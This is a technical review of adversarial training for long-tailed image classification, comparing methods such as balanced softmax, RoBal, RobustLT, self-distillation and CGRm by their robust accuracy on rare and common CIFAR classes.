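On the 10,000 test images, balanced softmax raised clean accuracy by 12.1 points (about 1,213 more correct answers) but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 2.4 points (about 240 more).

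Retraining only the last layer leaves the network's features unchanged, so it tests how many errors come from that layer. One epoch raised clean accuracy by 8.6 points, so the features already contained much of what the network needed to recognise rare classes. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 0.4 points. A biased last layer therefore explains many of the clean errors but few of the errors under attack.

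Re-sampling lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and robust accuracy by 3.9. At this ratio, it shows the network each truck image 50 times as often as each airplane image. Wu and colleagues note that such methods can overfit the rare classes and learn too little about the common ones. These accuracy figures are averages over all classes, so accuracy on trucks may still have risen. In Cho and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100-LT, a balanced resample also lowered the overall score but nearly doubled robust accuracy on the ten rarest classes.

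### RoBal and its most important part

Wu and colleagues' own method, RoBal, combines balanced softmax with three other components. One is the cosine classifier, which ignores the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. Another is the TRADES penalty on predictions that change under attack. The last is a margin, an amount by which the correct class has to beat its rivals during training:

mᵢ = (τ_m / s) × log(nᵢ / n_min) + m₀

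Here n_min is the size of the smallest class, s is the constant that multiplies the cosines, and τ_m and m₀ are tuned. The margin is larger for common classes. Wu and colleagues added it because balanced softmax makes head images so easy to fit that the network may learn poor features for them. With their settings at IR 50, the margin subtracts about 2.2 from the airplane score on airplane images and 1.0 from the truck score on truck images.

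In 2024 Yue and colleagues tested how much these additions contribute. They compared standard adversarial training, adversarial training with balanced softmax alone (AT-BSL) and the complete RoBal, all under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and network | Standard | AT-BSL | RoBal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ResNet-18 | 26.75% | 29.48% | 29.54% |
| CIFAR-10-LT, WideResNet-34-10 | 27.66% | 30.21% | 30.49% |
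| CIFAR-100-LT, ResNet-18 | 13.91% | 16.35% | 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, WideResNet-34-10 | 16.27% | 17.84% | 17.90% |

In all four comparisons, balanced softmax alone achieves at least 90% of RoBal's gain. Wu and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern when they tested RoBal's settings. Strengthening the class-size correction from zero to a moderate level raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.47% to 31.52%, while adding the part of the margin that depends on class size raised it only from 31.79% to 32.04%. When Yue and colleagues tuned RoBal's training settings as they had tuned their own, RoBal reached 31.61%, against 31.78% for AT-BSL.

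These figures are averages over all classes, and results for the tail are less consistent. On CIFAR-100-LT at IR 10, Cho and colleagues measured accuracy of 8.0% for RoBal and 12.4% for AT-BSL on the ten rarest classes under PGD. On CIFAR-10-LT, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy of 24.5% for RoBal and 22.6% for balanced softmax on the eight rarest classes under AutoAttack. RoBal's additions may help moderately rare classes without helping the very rarest.

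### More varied pictures

Unlike balanced softmax, data augmentation adds some information about what trucks look like, by altering the training pictures at random. Yue and colleagues combined AT-BSL with RandAugment, which picks from 14 operations such as rotation, shearing and changes in brightness. They applied the augmentation before the attack, because altering a picture afterwards disrupts the attacker's changes.

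On CIFAR-10-LT at IR 50, RandAugment raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.78% to 34.24% at the best checkpoint. Accuracy at the last checkpoint rose more, from 26.97% to 33.44%, because augmentation also prevented most of the robust overfitting. AutoAugment, a similar technique that uses learned combinations of operations, raised a WideResNet's accuracy at the best checkpoint from 32.80% to 37.15%. The augmented WideResNet scored 6.66 points higher than RoBal, but RoBal had no augmentation in this comparison.

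Yue and colleagues attribute the gain to the greater variety of examples. When they tested operations one at a time, only contrast changes improved robustness, and three others clearly lowered it. The network scored 32.12% with those three removed from RandAugment's list and 34.24% with the full list, so operations that lowered robustness on their own helped as part of a varied set.

This result is good evidence that lack of data matters. Several earlier studies concluded that, on balanced data, augmentation alone reduces overfitting but doesn't improve the best robust accuracy. A long-tailed set has fewer images, so added variety should help more there. The gain was larger at imbalance ratios of 50 and 100 (2.5 and 2.0 points) than at 10 and 20 (1.4 and 1.0 points). In Yue and colleagues' plots, robustness improved in almost every class, most clearly in the five rarest.

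### Learning from a balanced teacher

Cho and colleagues' self-distillation uses two networks of the same design. The teacher trains adversarially on a balanced resample of the long-tailed set. The student then trains on the original set with the loss

L = balanced softmax loss + α × distillation loss

The distillation loss is small when the student's output for the attacked picture is close to the teacher's output for the original. Unlike a plain label, the teacher's output can show, for example, that a certain truck looks rather like an automobile and not at all like a frog.

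The teacher doesn't have to be strong. On CIFAR-100-LT at IR 10, the balanced teacher's robust accuracy under PGD was 14.9% overall and 14.1% on the ten rarest classes, while its student reached 22.4% and 17.9%. Cho and colleagues also tried RoBal, REAT and AT-BSL networks as teachers. All three scored higher overall than the balanced teacher, but their students did worse than the balanced teacher's, especially on the tail. With the same resampling, raising α from its lowest to its highest setting increased the student's tail accuracy from 11.4% to 18.0%.

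Equal class frequencies in the teacher's training set evidently help, but they can't fully explain the gain, since the student outperformed the teacher on both measures. Soft outputs may also limit robust overfitting, as the student lost little accuracy between its best and last checkpoints. Longer training doesn't account for the gain, because when Cho and colleagues doubled AT-BSL's training to 200 epochs, its tail accuracy fell from 12.4% to 9.7%.

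Augmentation achieves much of the same improvement. Cho and colleagues added it to several methods and again measured robust accuracy on the ten rarest classes under PGD:

| Method | No augmentation | RandAugment | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBal | 8.0% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| AT-BSL | 12.4% | 16.8% | 16.4% |
| Self-distillation | 17.9% | 17.2% | 18.0% |

Self-distillation leads AT-BSL by 5.5 points without augmentation, but by 0.4 with RandAugment and 1.6 with AutoAugment. With 1,000 tail images, neither of the smaller leads exceeds sampling error. Self-distillation and augmentation therefore seem to make up for much the same shortage.

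### Larger attacks on rare classes

RobustLT, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, changes the strength of the training attack. It gives class c the budget

ε_c = ε × [ (1 − α) + α × √(log K_c) / M ]

where K_c is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class c. M is the average of √(log K) over the training images, which keeps the average budget at ε. The constant α sets how much the budget varies between classes. With α = 0.2 on CIFAR-10-LT at IR 50, the budget would be 6.4/255 for airplanes, 9.2/255 for cats and 11.3/255 for trucks. All budgets also start at zero and grow over the early part of training.

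According to the theory behind RobustLT, unequal budgets can cancel the boundary shift that class rarity causes. Two results suggest that this isn't the main way it works. If RobustLT and balanced softmax removed the same bias, RobustLT should help less when a network already uses balanced softmax, but it helped more. On CIFAR-10-LT, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.3 points for standard adversarial training, compared with 2.1 for RoBal and 2.9 for AT-BSL with augmentation, both of which use balanced softmax.

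When Zhao and colleagues added RobustLT to standard adversarial training, robust accuracy on the eight rarest classes rose from 13.2% to 18.6%, but clean accuracy on them rose only from 46.3% to 46.8%. Moving the boundary back should also help the network recognise unaltered tail images, as balanced softmax does. RobustLT may therefore improve robustness in some other way, perhaps through the gradual increase in attack strength, which affects every class.

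### Training on observed weaknesses

Balanced softmax and RobustLT set each class's emphasis in advance, based only on its size. TAET, the two-stage method from Wang and colleagues (2025), uses the network's actual losses instead. After a first stage on unaltered images, it minimises a weighted sum of three quantities: the average of the class losses, their squared deviations from that average, and the squares of each class's share of the total loss. Any class with a high loss therefore gets more emphasis, even a common one such as cats.

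CGRm, Zhao and colleagues' 2026 method, also considers which wrong class an attacked image ends up in. Every ten epochs it attacks a subset of the training images and gives each pair of classes a weight:

G_ij = P_ij × √(n_j / n_max) × A_ij

P_ij is the share of attacked images of class i that the network labels as class j. The square root is larger when j is a common class, and A_ij is larger when the two classes have similar features. CGRm keeps the three largest weights for each class i. For an attacked image of class y, the training loss then includes

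Σ G_yj × max(0, m − z_y + z_j)

This penalty is zero if the correct class beats class j by at least the margin m, and it grows as the lead shrinks. Suppose the network mistakes attacked trucks for automobiles and ships equally often, and both look equally like trucks. The penalty for automobiles would still be 4.6 times as heavy, because automobiles are much more common in training.

CGRm also includes balanced softmax, RobustLT's budgets and extra weight for classes with low robust accuracy. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of it in turn, with TRADES as the underlying training method. The last column follows from the other two, as in the earlier calculations of head accuracy:

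| Version of CGRm | All ten classes | Eight rarest | Two most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 34.92% | 27.06% | 66.4% |
| Without the margins | 35.41% | 24.61% | 78.6% |
| Without balanced softmax | 32.38% | 20.49% | 79.9% |
| With balanced softmax, but no margins or extra weights | 32.96% | 22.31% | 75.6% |

Balanced softmax is again the most important component. Tail classes lose 6.6 points when it is removed, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 when any other single component is removed. The margins raise performance on the tail but lower it on the head.

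### The methods under one protocol

Papers differ in their networks, settings and definitions of the tail, so the fairest comparison comes from a single study. Zhao and colleagues tested seven methods with a ResNet on CIFAR-10-LT at IR 50, under 20-step PGD. They added RobustLT and CGRm to standard adversarial training. The table below adds the accuracy on airplanes and automobiles, the gap, and how much of the narrowing comes from lower accuracy on those two classes.

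| Training method | All ten classes | Eight rarest | Two most common | Gap | Narrowing due to head losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.28% | 13.19% | 78.6% | 65 points | |
| RobustLT | 30.88% | 18.60% | 80.0% | 61 points | none |
| REAT | 31.41% | 21.91% | 69.4% | 47 points | 51% |
| Balanced softmax | 31.98% | 22.75% | 68.9% | 46 points | 50% |
| CGRm | 35.31% | 27.93% | 64.8% | 37 points | 48% |
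| TAET | 33.32% | 26.12% | 62.1% | 36 points | 56% |
| RoBal | 33.47% | 26.71% | 60.5% | 34 points | 57% |

None of these methods closes the gap, but the best roughly halve it. With every method except RobustLT, about half of the narrowing comes from the head classes getting worse. That share was a third in the two-class model, where class frequency is the only cause of the gap. Real tail classes seem to gain less for each point the head classes lose than that model predicts, as would be expected if a lack of data also limits their robustness.

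RoBal has the smallest gap, but CGRm is 4 points more accurate on head classes and 1 point more accurate on tail classes. Ranking the methods by gap alone would therefore favor the less accurate network.

RoBal's figures here are probably too high, because its cosine classifier weakens PGD. Zhao and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on a WideResNet, in a separate test with these results:

| Training method | All ten classes | Eight rarest | Two most common | Gap |
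|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.90% | 15.48% | 82.6% | 67 points |
| Balanced softmax | 29.64% | 22.59% | 57.8% | 35 points |
| RoBal | 32.29% | 24.53% | 63.3% | 39 points |
| CGRm | 33.01% | 25.09% | 64.7% | 40 points |

CGRm's lead over RoBal is now 1.4 points on the two most common classes and under a point on the eight rarest and overall, all within sampling error. Balanced softmax has the smallest gap but is the least accurate of the three corrected methods on both groups. Lower accuracy on the common classes accounts for 78% of its reduction in the gap, compared with 50% in the PGD test, so the balance between losses on common classes and gains on rare ones varies considerably with the network and the attack. The scores in the two tables are not directly comparable. Standard training scored 26.86% in Zhao and colleagues' PGD test of a WideResNet, lower than it does here under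 a stronger attack, so the networks or checkpoints must differ.

The comparison leaves out self-distillation. Cho and colleagues group airplanes and automobiles with the middle classes in their figures, so gains on the middle classes could hide a loss on those two.

### Is it an improvement if the head gets worse?

One argument for accepting some loss of robustness on head classes is that part of that robustness probably comes from the prediction bias Wu and colleagues described, not from the model having learned those classes better. Removing the bias has to lower head-class robustness somewhat, as it does in the two-class model.

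Rebalanced training also gains more robustness than it loses when every class counts equally. Under the PGD attack, CGRm correctly classified about 276 fewer of the 2,000 head images than standard training did, but 1,179 more of the 8,000 tail images. Balanced softmax classified 195 fewer head images and 765 more tail images correctly. The case for rebalancing is stronger if an attacker can choose which class to attack, because they can target the tail classes, which the head classes' extra robustness doesn't protect.

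A system's users may instead meet the classes in the same proportions as the training set. At IR 50, the two head classes then make up 59% of the images. If the classes within each group were equally robust, standard training would score 51.7% on that mix, CGRm 49.7% and RoBal 46.6%. CGRm does better than standard training only when the head classes make up less than about 52% of attacked images, and RoBal only when they make up less than 43%. For someone who depends on the head classes, RoBal raises the error rate under attack from 21% to 39%.

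A small gap has no value in itself, so whether losing accuracy on head classes is worthwhile depends on how much the tail classes gain and whether another method reaches the same tail accuracy with a smaller drop in head accuracy.

One combination of methods suggests that some of the losses are avoidable. When Zhao and colleagues added RobustLT to AWP, which perturbs the network's weights during training, the ResNet scored 27.1% on the tail and 75.2% on the head. Its tail accuracy matched RoBal's, and its head accuracy was almost 15 points higher. A WideResNet gave a similar result, but with a PreActResNet, RobustLT did not improve AWP's tail accuracy, which stayed near 18%. Zhang and colleagues, who designed RobustLT, found almost no overall gain from this combination under AutoAttack, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured a gain of almost 6 points with the same type of network. This disagreement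 is unexplained, so the combination is promising but not yet established.

For most purposes, a method that improves results on tail classes without worsening them on head classes is clearly better than standard training. If it does worsen results on head classes, it is better only for someone who gives the tail classes enough weight.

### More classes and stronger imbalance

On CIFAR-100-LT at IR 10, the gaps are much smaller. These figures come from the same PGD comparison by Zhao and colleagues, with the 80 rarest classes as the tail:

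| Training method | All classes | 80 rarest | 20 most common | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.40% | 13.34% | 23.6% | 10.3 points |
| Balanced softmax | 18.10% | 17.10% | 22.1% | 5.0 points |
| RoBal | 18.61% | 18.10% | 20.7% | 2.6 points |
| CGRm | 18.83% | 18.19% | 21.4% | 3.2 points |

RoBal and CGRm remove most of the gap, and only 30% to 40% of the narrowing comes from lower robust accuracy on head classes. That accuracy falls by 1.5 to 3 points, not much more than the sampling error on 2,000 images. But robust accuracy is still low for both groups, with more than 80% of tail images and nearly 80% of head images misclassified.

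Grouping 80 classes into one tail can also hide how a method performs on the rarest. In Cho and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset, RoBal did well on the ten most common classes but did hardly better than standard training on the ten rarest.

Stronger imbalance makes every method less effective on the rarest classes. Cho and colleagues varied the ratio on CIFAR-100-LT and measured robust accuracy on the ten rarest classes under PGD:

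| IR | RoBal | AT-BSL | Self-distillation | Gap with self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.9% | 18.2% | 20.9% | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 7.6% | 12.4% | 17.6% | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 5.4% | 10.4% | 13.3% | 7.1 points |
| 50 | 0.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 12.7 points |

The last column compares the ten rarest classes with the other ninety. At IR 50, the rarest class has only 10 training images, and the teacher used in self-distillation can only repeat them. Self-distillation's lead over AT-BSL shrinks to one point at this ratio, about the size of the sampling error.

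In Wu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10-LT, RoBal's gain over standard adversarial training under AutoAttack was 3.4 points at an imbalance ratio (IR) of 10, 5.6 at IR 20, 4.6 at IR 50 and 3.0 at IR 100. The gain peaks at IR 20 and then declines, which fits a growing shortage of tail images that reweighting can't replace. If class frequency were the only problem, correcting for it should help more as the imbalance grows.
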